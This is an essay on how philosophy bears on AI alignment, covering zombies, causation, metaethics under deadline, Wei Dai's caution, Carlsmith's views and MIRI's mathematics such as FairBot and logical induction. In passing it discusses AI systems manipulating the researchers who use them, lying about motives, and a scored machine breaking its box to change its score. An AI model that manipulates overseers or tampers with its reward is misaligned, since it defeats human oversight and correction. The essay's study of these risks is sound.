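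In a later online dispute, an undergraduate philosopher objected that the standard term is non-physicalism, and that people can believe in zombies without being epiphenomenalists. Suppose Anna burns her hand and says "I'm in pain". Interactionists think her pain is non-physical and made some of her neurons fire. They can add that in a zombie world some physical cause would make the same neurons fire, so Anna's zombie twin would say the same words. On this view, pain has effects in our world even though a painless twin is possible. The critic pointed out that the encyclopedia entry Yudkowsky had cited allows for this view.

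Yudkowsky replied that he had defined zombies correctly. They have the same atoms as us, moving according to the same laws, and the entry says that everything a zombie does must have a physical cause. So whatever zombies lack can't be a cause of our talk about pain. He said he had meant that philosophers are confused about what the thought experiment shows, not that they openly take it to prove epiphenomenalism. The critic answered that nobody had disputed the definition, and that calling something "the standard term" is misleading if the people concerned use a different one.

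I think the critic is right about this. Yudkowsky has an argument that believers in zombies *ought* to be epiphenomenalists, but he presented it as a report of what they believe. The argument is strongest against people who think physical causes account for everything that happens in our world. Interactionists deny that, so he needed to argue with them too.

A philosopher with a doctorate on consciousness also sided with the critic but defended Yudkowsky against the charge of incompetence. The philosopher said that the error is subtle, that many specialists do argue from zombies to epiphenomenalism by adding plausible assumptions, and that Yudkowsky had probably read some of them.

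Most philosophers share Yudkowsky's conclusion that zombies are impossible, though perhaps not his reasons. In 2020, just over half thought zombies were either inconceivable or conceivable but impossible, while 24.4% thought they were possible. In 2008, Yudkowsky had cited the open debate about zombies as proof that philosophy was too slow for him. Philosophy is still too slow for him, since belief that zombies are possible fell only from 23.3% to 19.9% at similar departments over the eleven years to 2020.

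### A philosopher's view of LessWrong

The most sympathetic reply came from "djc", a commenter on Muehlhauser's *Philosophy* who described himself as a professional philosopher. He wrote that it was "perfectly healthy" for people on LessWrong to mostly ignore his field. He was more interested in whether his field could learn from them, and asked for a list of their contributions. The two he knew of were the ideas about friendly AI and a group of new decision theories, including Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

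Readers noticed that the username djc matched David John Chalmers's initials and that djc had mentioned PhilPapers elsewhere. One reader called this "far from conclusive evidence" but still bet that djc was Chalmers. Chalmers later said in a public question-and-answer session that communities with their own distinctive assumptions are important for progress in philosophy. This is very close to djc's earlier claim that philosophers can make progress in relative isolation because they work out what follows from their assumptions instead of arguing about them. According to djc, they usually make mistakes and reinvent old ideas as a result, but they also have new ones.

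djc had already tried to bring one of the new ideas back to the profession. He sent Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, which is over a hundred pages long, to five of the world's leading decision theorists. Those who replied "clearly hadn't grasped the main idea". Given their expertise, djc blamed the paper's lack of clarity. Several LessWrong readers also had trouble with it. One got sore eyes after twenty pages, and another couldn't follow an early example about chewing gum. Muehlhauser answered that this was why he was campaigning for Yudkowsky and his colleagues to write up their ideas in standard form.

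So LessWrong's isolation had led to an idea that an expert thought worth the attention of the best people in the field, but had also left it in a form they couldn't use. This hurt Yudkowsky too, because they were best able to find a flaw in the theory.

### Causation as a test case

Judea Pearl's theory of causation, which Yudkowsky admires, is a good test of how much philosophy an engineer can afford to ignore.

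Suppose air pressure drops on 30% of days, and each drop makes a barometer fall and brings a storm. Nothing else causes either of them. If you see the barometer fall, you can be certain a storm is coming, but if you push the needle down yourself, the chance of a storm is still 30%. A program that has data only on how often the two occur together can't tell these cases apart. Pearl gives it a diagram with arrows from pressure to the barometer and from pressure to storms. To work out what pushing the needle would do, the program deletes the arrow into the barometer, sets the needle to "low" and recalculates. No arrow leads from the barometer to the storm, so the chance of a storm stays at 30%.

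Philosophers had long asked a similar question. On a counterfactual account of causation, the drop in pressure caused the storm if there would have been no storm without it. Muehlhauser says Pearl's "triumphant" work built on accounts of this kind. This fits the claim, made in the argument over modal logic, that Pearl had proved his calculus equivalent to David Lewis's approach. If Pearl had dismissed the philosophers because they couldn't program "would have", he would have rejected work he needed.

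Engineers could use Pearl's theory without waiting for philosophers to agree on what causation is. Philosophers still disagreed in 2020, about two decades after Pearl set out his theory. In a PhilPeople survey that year, 37.2% of respondents favoured an account on which causes make a difference to their effects, as in counterfactual theories. Another 22.5% preferred one based on physical processes, 20.5% thought causation was primitive, meaning that nothing more basic explains it, and 4.1% thought it didn't exist.

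The example of causation therefore supports Muehlhauser's advice to read selectively more than it supports ignoring the field. Muehlhauser didn't think everyone had to work that way. He said that Yudkowsky had made most of his philosophical progress alone, while trying to solve problems in AI, and only afterwards looked for the standard position closest to his own. This worked well enough for free will, where Yudkowsky ended up close to the majority view. The approach is riskier when he rejects the standard position, because the people who hold it are the most likely to know what is wrong with his alternative.

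## Working to a deadline

Nobody building an AI can answer every philosophical question first, so they have to choose which to work on. Nick Bostrom suggests a way to choose in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*. He thinks of a discovery as moving information from a later date to an earlier one. Its value is the value of having the information sooner, which may be far less than the value of the information itself.

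Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem in 2030 that somebody else would have proved in 2035. The world gets the theorem five years earlier, which is worth nothing if nobody has a use for it before 2035. Bostrom repeats a colleague's joke that a Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, indicates that the winner could have done something important and didn't. He makes an exception for answers that people can use immediately, either for a practical purpose or for urgent further work.

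Nick Bostrom criticizes academic philosophy for working on questions that could be left until later. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, he expects later people or machines to be better equipped than we are to answer many old questions. In mathematics, AI systems are already proving theorems that people had failed to prove for decades. The question of why anything exists can therefore wait, but we need to know how a powerful AI should treat people before somebody switches it on.

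When the group discussed the chapter in 2015, people disagreed widely about when that would be. The guide quotes Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, who said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a problem in hundreds of years, but he saw no productive way to work on it yet. A member of the group replied that overcrowding on Mars would be easy to notice, but the moment when safety research becomes possible might not be, and might come too late.

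Another member thought the hardest questions in Bostrom's book were about what we mean by "value", and that an ideal ruler would slow down science until philosophy caught up. Bostrom could agree that those questions are urgent, since his rule postpones only the philosophy that an AI won't need. But to apply the rule, we have to know what the AI will do, because a machine that runs the world would need a theory of welfare, while one that only books flights might not.

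### Treating probable premises as settled

Yudkowsky also uses the deadline to decide when to stop arguing. For example, he says reductionism seems "extremely likely to be true", so a project can treat it as settled to save time. A start-up founder similarly assumes that her customers will still have phones next year.

He also encourages people to attempt problems that have been open for centuries. He thinks confusion exists only in people's minds, so every confusing question must have some way out, and looking for it may be worth the effort. He adds that this doesn't mean anyone will find it quickly. His argument gives him a reason to start work on goodness, but not to expect to finish by a particular date.

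Treating one very probable premise as settled is sensible, but doing it repeatedly is risky. Suppose an AI design will work only if ten premises are all true, and each is 95% likely to be true whether or not the others are. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. The designer is right to be confident about each premise, but there is about a 40% chance that at least one is false.

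| Independent premises | 90% likely each | 95% likely each | 99% likely each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

We can't multiply like this if the premises are closely linked. For example, Yudkowsky takes as settled both reductionism and the claim that human thought is computable, and the second is much easier to believe if a brain is made only of simple parts following uniform laws. If ten premises, each 95% likely, were either all true or all false, the chance that all were true would be 95%. If no two of them could be false at once, the ten 5% chances of error would add up to 50%, leaving a 50% chance that all were true. So if we know only that each premise is 95% likely, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

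Yudkowsky's premises about physics are probably near the top of that range, because they are parts of one picture of the world. But someone designing an AI to do good might need other premises that reductionism doesn't imply, such as that all human brains compute nearly the same moral function, that people would reach the same moral conclusions whatever order they heard the arguments in, or that we should take one box in Newcomb's problem. None of these is close to certain, so Yudkowsky's rule doesn't cover them, though a designer in a hurry might be tempted to apply it anyway.

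More debate could help in principle. Raising each of the ten independent premises from 95% to 99% would increase the chance that all ten are true from 60% to 90%. But if each took two years of argument, one after another, the designer would need twenty years. Academic philosophers would probably take even longer, since their support for physicalism grew by less than one percentage point in eleven years. Finding a design that needs fewer premises might be quicker. With five premises at 95% each, the chance that all are true would be 77%.

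### Dai's comparison with cryptography

Wei Dai thinks alignment researchers are far too confident about their premises. *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, which he posted on 12 November 2025, begins with a story from his internship in a software company's cryptography department. Someone elsewhere in the company had invented a pseudorandom number generator and wanted to use it in a product. Such a generator is secure only if nobody can predict its next output from its earlier ones without knowing its secret starting number. Dai had no experience of breaking these systems, but he quickly found a way to break this one, and the inventor agreed to use an established algorithm instead.

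Cryptographers have so many experiences like this that they tell everyone "don't roll your own crypto". Dai would like philosophers and alignment researchers to be as cautious, but he thinks they rarely get such a clear demonstration that they are wrong. Usually, a critic can only show that a theory has a strange implication, which someone who believes the theory can accept. For example, if goodness is total welfare, a million people with a welfare of 1 each are better than a thousand people with 100 each. Philosophers also have no theory of ethics that they all trust the way cryptographers trust the established algorithm.

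A reader objected that Dai's advice suits software engineers but would harm researchers, who have to invent better algorithms. The reader thought LessWrong was more like the researchers. Dai pointed to his footnote in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics*, where he says that people should keep thinking up new theories. He objects to building them into very consequential systems before other people have reviewed them extensively and agreed that they are probably right.

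Someone else asked what the analogy was, given that every well-studied metaethical theory has known problems. Dai answered that people are overconfident in both fields. In philosophy, people confidently hold positions that contradict one another, accept conclusions they themselves find absurd instead of becoming less certain of the premises, and have explored only a tiny part of the space of possible arguments. Another commenter had seen people be just as overconfident about their ordinary intuitions as about strange conclusions. If so, that is more reason to worry about overconfidence.

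One commenter thought philosophers do sometimes get clean attacks and then ignore them. In a college class, he had learned an argument that nobody has abstract ideas, because when you try to imagine "dog" in the abstract, you always imagine some particular dog. He applied this to the idea of an abstract idea. If he was imagining a particular abstract idea, there was at least one, and if he wasn't, the argument failed in this case. His professor shrugged. The commenter thought a mathematician or scientist would have been bothered, but the attack isn't quite as clean as he supposed. People can imagine a particular unicorn although there are no unicorns, so perhaps he was only imagining something he mistook for an abstract idea. The generator's inventor had no such reply to Dai's attack on it.

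A more basic objection is that disagreement alone shouldn't make us uncertain. A commenter suggested asking why people have different intuitions and trusting those with a respectable cause. For example, some philosophers feel that certain acts are wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. These philosophers come from societies that reward strong moral beliefs, so their feeling may be poor evidence. This approach is close to Yudkowsky's method of looking for the mental process behind a puzzle, and is better than counting how many people hold each view. But the commenter wasn't fully satisfied with his own explanation, and moral realists would dispute it.

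### Whether a small team could be sure

Three weeks later, in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai (2025) applied the argument to MIRI's plan, around 2013, to build a world-altering Friendly AI. He thought the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. In the comments, he said that solving contested philosophical problems on a deadline, to build the solutions into an AI, is "not a good plan". He considers it especially bad if most professional philosophers think the solutions are wrong.

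Dai's main worry was about problems that a small team wouldn't notice in time. A careful team would realise that it couldn't be confident enough to switch the machine on, which would make the plan pointless, and switching it on anyway would be reckless. His earlier post, *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, quotes Carl Shulman, who had worked at MIRI, in defence of small teams. Shulman thought that one purpose of such a team was to be able to abandon a design it couldn't show to be safe. MIRI did eventually change course, after deciding that its alignment research would come too late. But a team can only stop for dangers it recognises, so being able to stop wouldn't address Dai's main worry.

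Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, volunteered to defend MIRI in a comment he described as about 75% his honest opinion. He said that listing a plan's faults doesn't refute it if its supporters always thought it was terrible but better than the alternatives. He argued that if somebody is going to build superintelligent AI anyway, any other project will also have to rely on contested philosophy and miss hidden problems. Dai's alternative was to delay AI while raising a generation of exceptionally intelligent people, for example through embryo selection. Byrnes expected more geniuses to speed up dangerous AI research as well as safety research, so that we would reach the same situation sooner.

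They also disagreed about whether MIRI had shortened the deadline. Dai said the plan predictably inspired others, including DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race. Byrnes doubted that the plan itself had much effect. He thought Yudkowsky had more likely sped things up by giving talks about AI and introducing people to each other, which he could have done without planning to build anything.

In the same discussion, a researcher said that a team with a real solution should probably go ahead if it had checked everything three or four times and worked out governance responsibly. Dai replied that nobody could trust such checks by a small team working quickly and in secret. Experts have published security proofs for widely used systems, and others later found some of those systems insecure because a proof relied on a false assumption, such as one about what an attacker could do. People with good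 reasons to look for mistakes had reviewed those proofs publicly, and a secretive team would lack such review. The researcher later objected that arguing from other people's overconfidence "proves too much". An expert can know that a system is secure against certain kinds of attack, even though plenty of amateurs are wrong about the security of their own systems.

The failed security proofs are still Dai's best argument, but his standard is so high that philosophers might never meet it. He himself wrote in the earlier post that "virtually no significant problems have been fully solved" in the history of philosophy. When a reader asked what people should do if they can't use their own metaethics, he suggested:

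- designing AI so that the result is acceptable under every metaethical theory that people now find plausible, and explaining why
- trying to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how philosophical reasoning can succeed
- if both look too hard, making this clear to company leaders, officials and the public
- supporting a pause in AI development.

A reader found it odd to warn people against developing their own metaethics and then recommend developing their own metaphilosophy. Dai answered that fewer people have worked on metaphilosophy, so somebody has a better chance of making a discovery that convinces everyone, though he doesn't think this is very likely.

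Designing AI to work under every plausible theory is more promising, because it requires fewer premises. *Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026) proposes roughly this. The AI would work under a constitution rather than a final theory of the good. The constitution would preserve the people and institutions needed for moral philosophy to continue, and guarantee a minimum of welfare to every existing being that matters morally. But whoever wrote it would have to decide which beings matter, and moral philosophers disagree about that too.

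### Leaving the philosophy to AI

Dai also has to answer people who think AI can do the philosophy. In 2023, a writer on LessWrong argued that nobody needs to solve metaethics before building an "intent-aligned" AI, one that tries to carry out each command as the user meant it. Suppose the user says "maximise ethical goodness". If asked at that moment, the user would have said that goodness might include things they hadn't thought of, and that its meaning wouldn't change if power later corrupted them. Both answers are part of what the user meant, so the AI has to respect them. If the AI is at least as good at metaethics as the user, it can do the rest of the thinking.

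The same writer admitted that this could still go wrong. The user might be selfish, or have somewhat different moral views from everyone else. Weaker AIs might also have damaged people's judgement before anyone gave the command. In the writer's deliberately silly example, AI-powered advertising is so persuasive that the user sincerely orders the stronger AI to fill the universe with Coca-Cola.

Dai has suggested that people might reach opposite moral conclusions if they heard the same arguments in a different order. If he is right, what the user meant by "goodness" may not determine an answer, and the AI would have to choose an order itself. Skill at working out what people mean wouldn't help it choose, because the user didn't mean anything that specific.

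Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* in a personal capacity. He thinks much of philosophy consists of extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases, for example when we ask whether our moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs. There may be no objectively correct way to extend them, but we could still care that an AI does it our way, even if we can't say what our way is. He therefore writes about "human-like" philosophy and not just correct philosophy.

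Carlsmith expects a superintelligent AI to be capable of human-like philosophy, since it would know how people reason. He worries more about whether it would reason that way when deciding what to do. But he doesn't think we have to settle ethics or consciousness beforehand, or even know how we would settle them. He wants AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue, and he thinks an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives. If it is unsure about something else, it can often ask. Borderline cases may also matter less. Someone who values life might be unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but whatever makes it borderline may also make it less valuable to them.

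Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. A superintelligent AI could influence people in ways they have never encountered and can't understand, so it would have to extend our concept of manipulation to these cases as we would want. Asking us wouldn't be a reliable safeguard, because people who have been manipulated may well approve of it. The problem is also urgent, because Carlsmith would like to use early AIs to help with the harder philosophy, and those AIs may already be able to manipulate the researchers using them.

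So in Carlsmith's view, most of philosophy doesn't have to be finished before the deadline, but something very difficult still does. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, says that defending people against manipulation by AI may require solving metaphilosophy, which he thinks could take several decades at least, judging by the progress of metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics. Carlsmith thinks researchers can start now, using much the same methods as for other research that is hard to check. If good judgement about manipulation depends on a theory of philosophical reasoning, Dai's estimate is the relevant one. People need no such theory to teach their children not to manipulate others, which gives some hope for Carlsmith's view, although children don't become vastly more persuasive than their parents, as AIs might.

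### How anyone would check the answers

Carlsmith admits that ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects where experiments are difficult. We can grade an AI's forecasts when the events happen, or test it on older questions. In ethics, we can find out what people come to agree on, but not whether they are right.

The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a 2026 guest essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay gives roughly 60% odds that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans seem to have some philosophical knowledge even though evolution didn't select us for philosophy, whereas developers could train AIs for it directly. The essay rates current models' answers below those of PhD students but above those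 of most undergraduates.

One plan is an "escalating ladder", in which philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with them. This produces AIs slightly better at philosophy than the philosophers, and those AIs grade the next generation, and so on. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and the plan relies on this. On Forethought's podcast, Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that AIs can grade their successors as well as the plan requires. Small failures would add up. If each generation had a 90% chance of judging the next correctly, independently of the others, the chance of ten correct judgements in a row would be only about 35%.

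Bentham's Bulldog suggests training several different AIs and trusting the conclusions they converge on. Their agreement would be good evidence if they made their mistakes independently. But developers train most models on much the same human writing, so the AIs may converge on a mistake that people have made for centuries.

The essay prefers a plan by Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different rules for reasoning, giving more weight to intuition in some and to simplicity in others. They would find out which rules work best in mathematics, science and forecasting, where they can check the answers, and then put philosophical questions to the AIs that use those rules. The essay acknowledges that good rules may not be enough, because an AI may also need the right starting intuitions. Two AIs could forecast equally well and disagree about whether total or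 average welfare matters, because no forecast depends on the answer.

Shulman's plan works best if philosophy resembles the subjects whose answers we can check. Timothy Williamson, the philosopher who urged his colleagues to be more precise, thinks it does. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) summarises his view that philosophy is a science in the sense that mathematics is, and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. On this view, philosophers make progress through the small contributions of thousands of people, and they share many methods with scientists. If so, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy, and developers could set many copies to work on small parts of a problem.

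The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. In the comments, Dai pointed out that people have formalised the methods of mathematics and science, though imperfectly. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Dai says there is "nothing even remotely like them for philosophy". He thinks this helps explain why both people and AIs make faster progress in mathematics and science, and he asked how Williamson would explain the difference.

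Another commenter suggested that geometers can define "point" and "line" and move on, but philosophers also study how people form concepts, and they have to use concepts to do it. That would explain why philosophy is hard to formalise, but it supports Dai more than Williamson. People did excellent science long before anyone formalised its methods, as a defender of Williamson could point out, but they could correct their mistakes with experiments.

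Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, asked why almost nobody else was working on the subject. One commenter replied that he was building a company and expected to learn more about philosophy that way than by thinking in isolation. He argued that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify. The commenter said it had helped him with his own values and with practical decisions. That is plausible, but it is hard to see how a company could test whether we should maximise total or average welfare.

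The same commenter doubted that there is any correct way to do philosophy. Another reader concluded that this makes the subject more urgent, because if there is no correct method for AIs to discover, we should decide which methods we endorse before we hand philosophy over to machines smarter than us. Metaphilosophy is then urgent by Bostrom's rule that we can leave a question to our successors if they are better equipped to answer it. We can't leave them the question of how they should reason, because they will already be reasoning in some way when they consider it.

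### Where the deadline stands

In 2016 Yudkowsky asked for answers within years or decades, and ten years have passed. On 25 November 2026, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*. Legg means, roughly, an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. Such a machine wouldn't necessarily be able to take over the world or make anyone's values permanent, so the deadline for some philosophical questions may be later. But it could probably do a lot of the research needed to build a machine that could do those things, and Carlsmith's worry about manipulation would already apply.

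Governments could postpone the deadline through legislation, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies developing the most advanced AI would have to assess the risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Over four models in a row, the waits would add up to a year at most.

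A year would be useful for finding faults in a particular model, but Dai thinks some of these problems may need several decades. Amodei opposes a general pause. In his more recent work, Bostrom warns that a pause could drive development underground or encourage countries to cheat on agreements, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*. Computing power could also accumulate during a pause, making superintelligence arrive more abruptly and leaving less time to correct a philosophical mistake.

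## From philosophy to mathematics to code at MIRI

In a 2013 post for MIRI, Muehlhauser wrote that a few pieces of philosophy had already moved along his path from philosophy to mathematics to engineering. He thought causation had reached engineering. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, had become mathematics, but engineers had built approximations only for very limited uses. Researchers had also turned toy versions of two questions about self-modifying AI into mathematics, though Muehlhauser did not call the original questions solved.

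Muehlhauser warned that people tend to leave something out when they turn philosophy into mathematics. Some sophisticated thinkers had called Solomonoff induction a perfect theory of how to learn from experience, but he said it doesn't fully solve that problem, for fairly subtle reasons. Checking the proofs wouldn't have exposed the gap, because a theorem about Solomonoff induction is true whether or not it is the theory philosophers were looking for.

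### Starting with an enormous computer

MIRI chose its mathematical problems by asking what its researchers still couldn't solve if the task were much easier, for example if they had a very simple goal and unlimited computing power. In a 2015 post, MIRI explained that it then kept the problems that it could work on productively with mathematics, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to solve, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

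The post's main example is a computer the size of Jupiter that should fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four others, but nobody knew how to write the program.

Researchers would have known what to write if an indestructible box gave the machine a score. The program would treat every possible program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box. It would discard the hypotheses that contradict what it has seen, give more weight to the simpler ones that remain, and take the actions that they predict will score highest. It would never have to look inside a hypothesis. (If the machine could break the box, its best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.)

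The program receives no outside score for diamonds, so it has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world. It also has to keep making diamond after it learns that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Solomonoff induction doesn't help with this, because it predicts what the machine will observe without identifying the objects that cause those observations.

MIRI didn't intend anyone to run these programs. It compared them to probability theory, which AI engineers use constantly although none of them builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. The aim was to understand a system before switching it on, because tests can miss the failures that matter. In 2002, for instance, Bird and Layzell used a simple evolutionary program to design an oscillating circuit. One design worked by using the tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplifying a signal from a nearby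 computer. A test on a simulated circuit board without radio waves would not have revealed this.

The imaginary computer should preferably be finite. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* notes that infinite cases have their own mathematical pitfalls, so showing that a problem needs only a vast finite machine can be an improvement.

Assuming this much power can also remove the difficulty the researchers wanted to study. *Unbounded analysis* gives an example from MIRI's work on self-modifying AI. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor with the same goals. If it can simulate the successor exactly, it can check everything the successor will do, which seems to solve the problem. But the AI has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each successor would be weaker than the last. MIRI's researchers therefore required the AI to approve its successor by general reasoning, without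 predicting each of its actions. They then allowed it an unlimited search for logical proofs, but still couldn't solve the problem. They worked on it for roughly nine years, entirely on paper, before anyone tried to run a toy version.

A commenter on *MIRI's Approach* thought that so much computing power might make the problem harder. A machine that predicts the very distant future has to consider an enormous number of possible worlds, and defining which of them are good becomes almost impossible. *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* answers this kind of objection. Any solution that works on a small computer also works on a large one, which doesn't have to use its extra power, so removing the limit can't make a problem harder. That is correct, but the objection still matters because researchers who imagine a computer the size of Jupiter may spend years on difficulties that only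 such a computer would have.

### Superrationality and FairBot

The idea that Muehlhauser considered mostly finished was Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality". Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, applied it to the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. These are the payoffs that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use:

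| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | You both get $1,000,000 | You get nothing, the other gets $1,001,000 |
| You defect | You get $1,001,000, the other gets nothing | You both get $1,000 |

Whatever the other player does, you get $1,000 more by defecting. If you both reason like this, you each get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Hofstadter thought that two players who know they are equally rational should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. Decision theorists dispute this, and it's unclear from the argument how alike the players have to be.

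A programmer can replace "knowing how the other player thinks" with "reading the other player's source code". In the 1980s, J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee each described a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit this program, but it defects against a version of itself with slightly different code. A program can instead simulate its opponent, but this fails when two such programs meet, because each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

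*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot that avoids both problems. FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. If its axioms don't prove falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do when they play each other. If both cooperate, each has acted correctly, but it also seems consistent for both to find no proof and defect. The answer comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The notation □A means "there is a proof of A from the standard axioms of arithmetic". Löb's theorem states that if the axioms prove □A → A ("if A is provable, then A is true"), they also prove A. The axioms therefore prove □A → A only for statements that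 they already prove, which is surprising because we might expect them to prove it for every statement.

Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The proof then goes as follows:

1. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does, so □A → B. For the same reason, □B → A.
2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
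3. Anyone who has a proof of "A and B" can extract a proof of A and a proof of B.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if "A and B" is provable, it is true. In symbols, □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. The axioms prove step 4, so by Löb's theorem they also prove "A and B".

Each FairBot can therefore find a proof that the other will cooperate, and they both get $1,000,000. They don't need identical code, and their axioms can differ somewhat. The appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same proof to show that neither programmer could gain by submitting a different program. A program that defected against FairBot would get at most $1,000, because FairBot would defect too.

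The result depends on FairBot looking for proofs of cooperation. A program could instead defect if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperate. The same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", prove that two of these programs defect against each other.

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) considered FairBots that only check proofs up to a certain length. He proved that two of them cooperate if the limit is large enough, although one might expect both to run out of proofs and defect. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation by computer. Two of the researchers behind FairBot also wrote a program that works out how agents of this type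 will treat one another, although the agents themselves would often be far too slow to use.

FairBot isn't ideal even in theory. It cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect and get another $1,000. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but not with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Barasz and colleagues then looked for a best possible agent of this type and found several obstacles to defining one.

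The mathematics also leaves out part of Hofstadter's idea. He was writing about people, who can't read each other's source code and have to judge how similar they are from much weaker evidence. People need to make that judgment when deciding whether to trust a stranger, though it may not be needed to get two AI programs to cooperate.

### Logical induction

Probability theory deals well with whether a covered coin is heads, but badly with whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, because the answer to the second question already follows from what we know. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Any true statement of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so if the digit is a 7, a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of that as it is of 1 + 1 = 2. A real reasoner that hasn't done the calculation should be unsure, and MIRI's researchers wanted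 to know what probability it should assign.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) answered with an imaginary stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share, so a probability of 50% means a price of 50 cents. Each day a slow process proves a few more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders decide what to buy and sell.

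The reasoner satisfies the "logical induction criterion" if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Traders may use any strategy that a reasonably efficient program can generate. ("Reasonably efficient" means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.)

For example, suppose the reasoner prices every statement like "this digit of π is a 7" at 50 cents. A trader sells it one share for each of a thousand digits and collects $500. About a hundred of the digits turn out to be 7s, so the trader pays out about $100 and keeps $400. After a million digits the profit is about $400,000, and it keeps growing as long as the price stays at 50 cents. A reasoner that satisfies the criterion therefore can't keep the price at 50 cents.

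Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if nobody can efficiently predict the late digits of π, the reasoner's probability that a given late digit is a 7 approaches 10%. A trader who sells a thousand shares at 10 cents each collects $100 and pays out about $100.

Traders can also profit from contradictions. Suppose the reasoner is certain that a program will output 0 and also certain that it will output 1. A trader can sell one share of each for a total of $2 and pay out at most $1. The reasoner must learn to avoid patterns of mistakes like this, often long before it can run the programs.

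This criterion is a good answer to Muehlhauser's worry about leaving something out. Nobody had a definition of good reasoning under logical uncertainty, so researchers had collected properties that such reasoning ought to have, some dating back to 1950. For example, good reasoners should be right about 70% of the time when they are 70% sure, and shouldn't be certain of anything without a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that their single criterion implies versions of many of these properties. That is evidence that it captures much of what people had been looking for, because most of the list predates the criterion.

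They also found an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, so the idea passes the compile test. But they call their account "ultimately impractical". The algorithm uses computing power very inefficiently, and most of its guarantees apply only eventually, with poor limits on how long that might take. The theorem therefore offers no useful guarantee to someone who needs a probability for one particular digit by a deadline. The algorithm also lacks a way to choose which questions are worth thinking about, which anyone with limited time has to do.

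### Functional decision theory

In Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking only the closed box gets you $990,000 on average, and taking both boxes gets you $11,000. The philosophical question is whether these averages should guide your choice when the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty.

Causal decision theory ranks actions only by their effects. Taking one box can't put money in it, so the theory recommends taking both. Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news, which is taking one box. Yudkowsky and Soares think both theories give the wrong recommendation in some cases. To argue against evidential decision theory, they imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a hidden lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Deciding to smoke would be bad news because it would suggest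 you have the lesion, so evidential decision theory recommends giving up a harmless pleasure.

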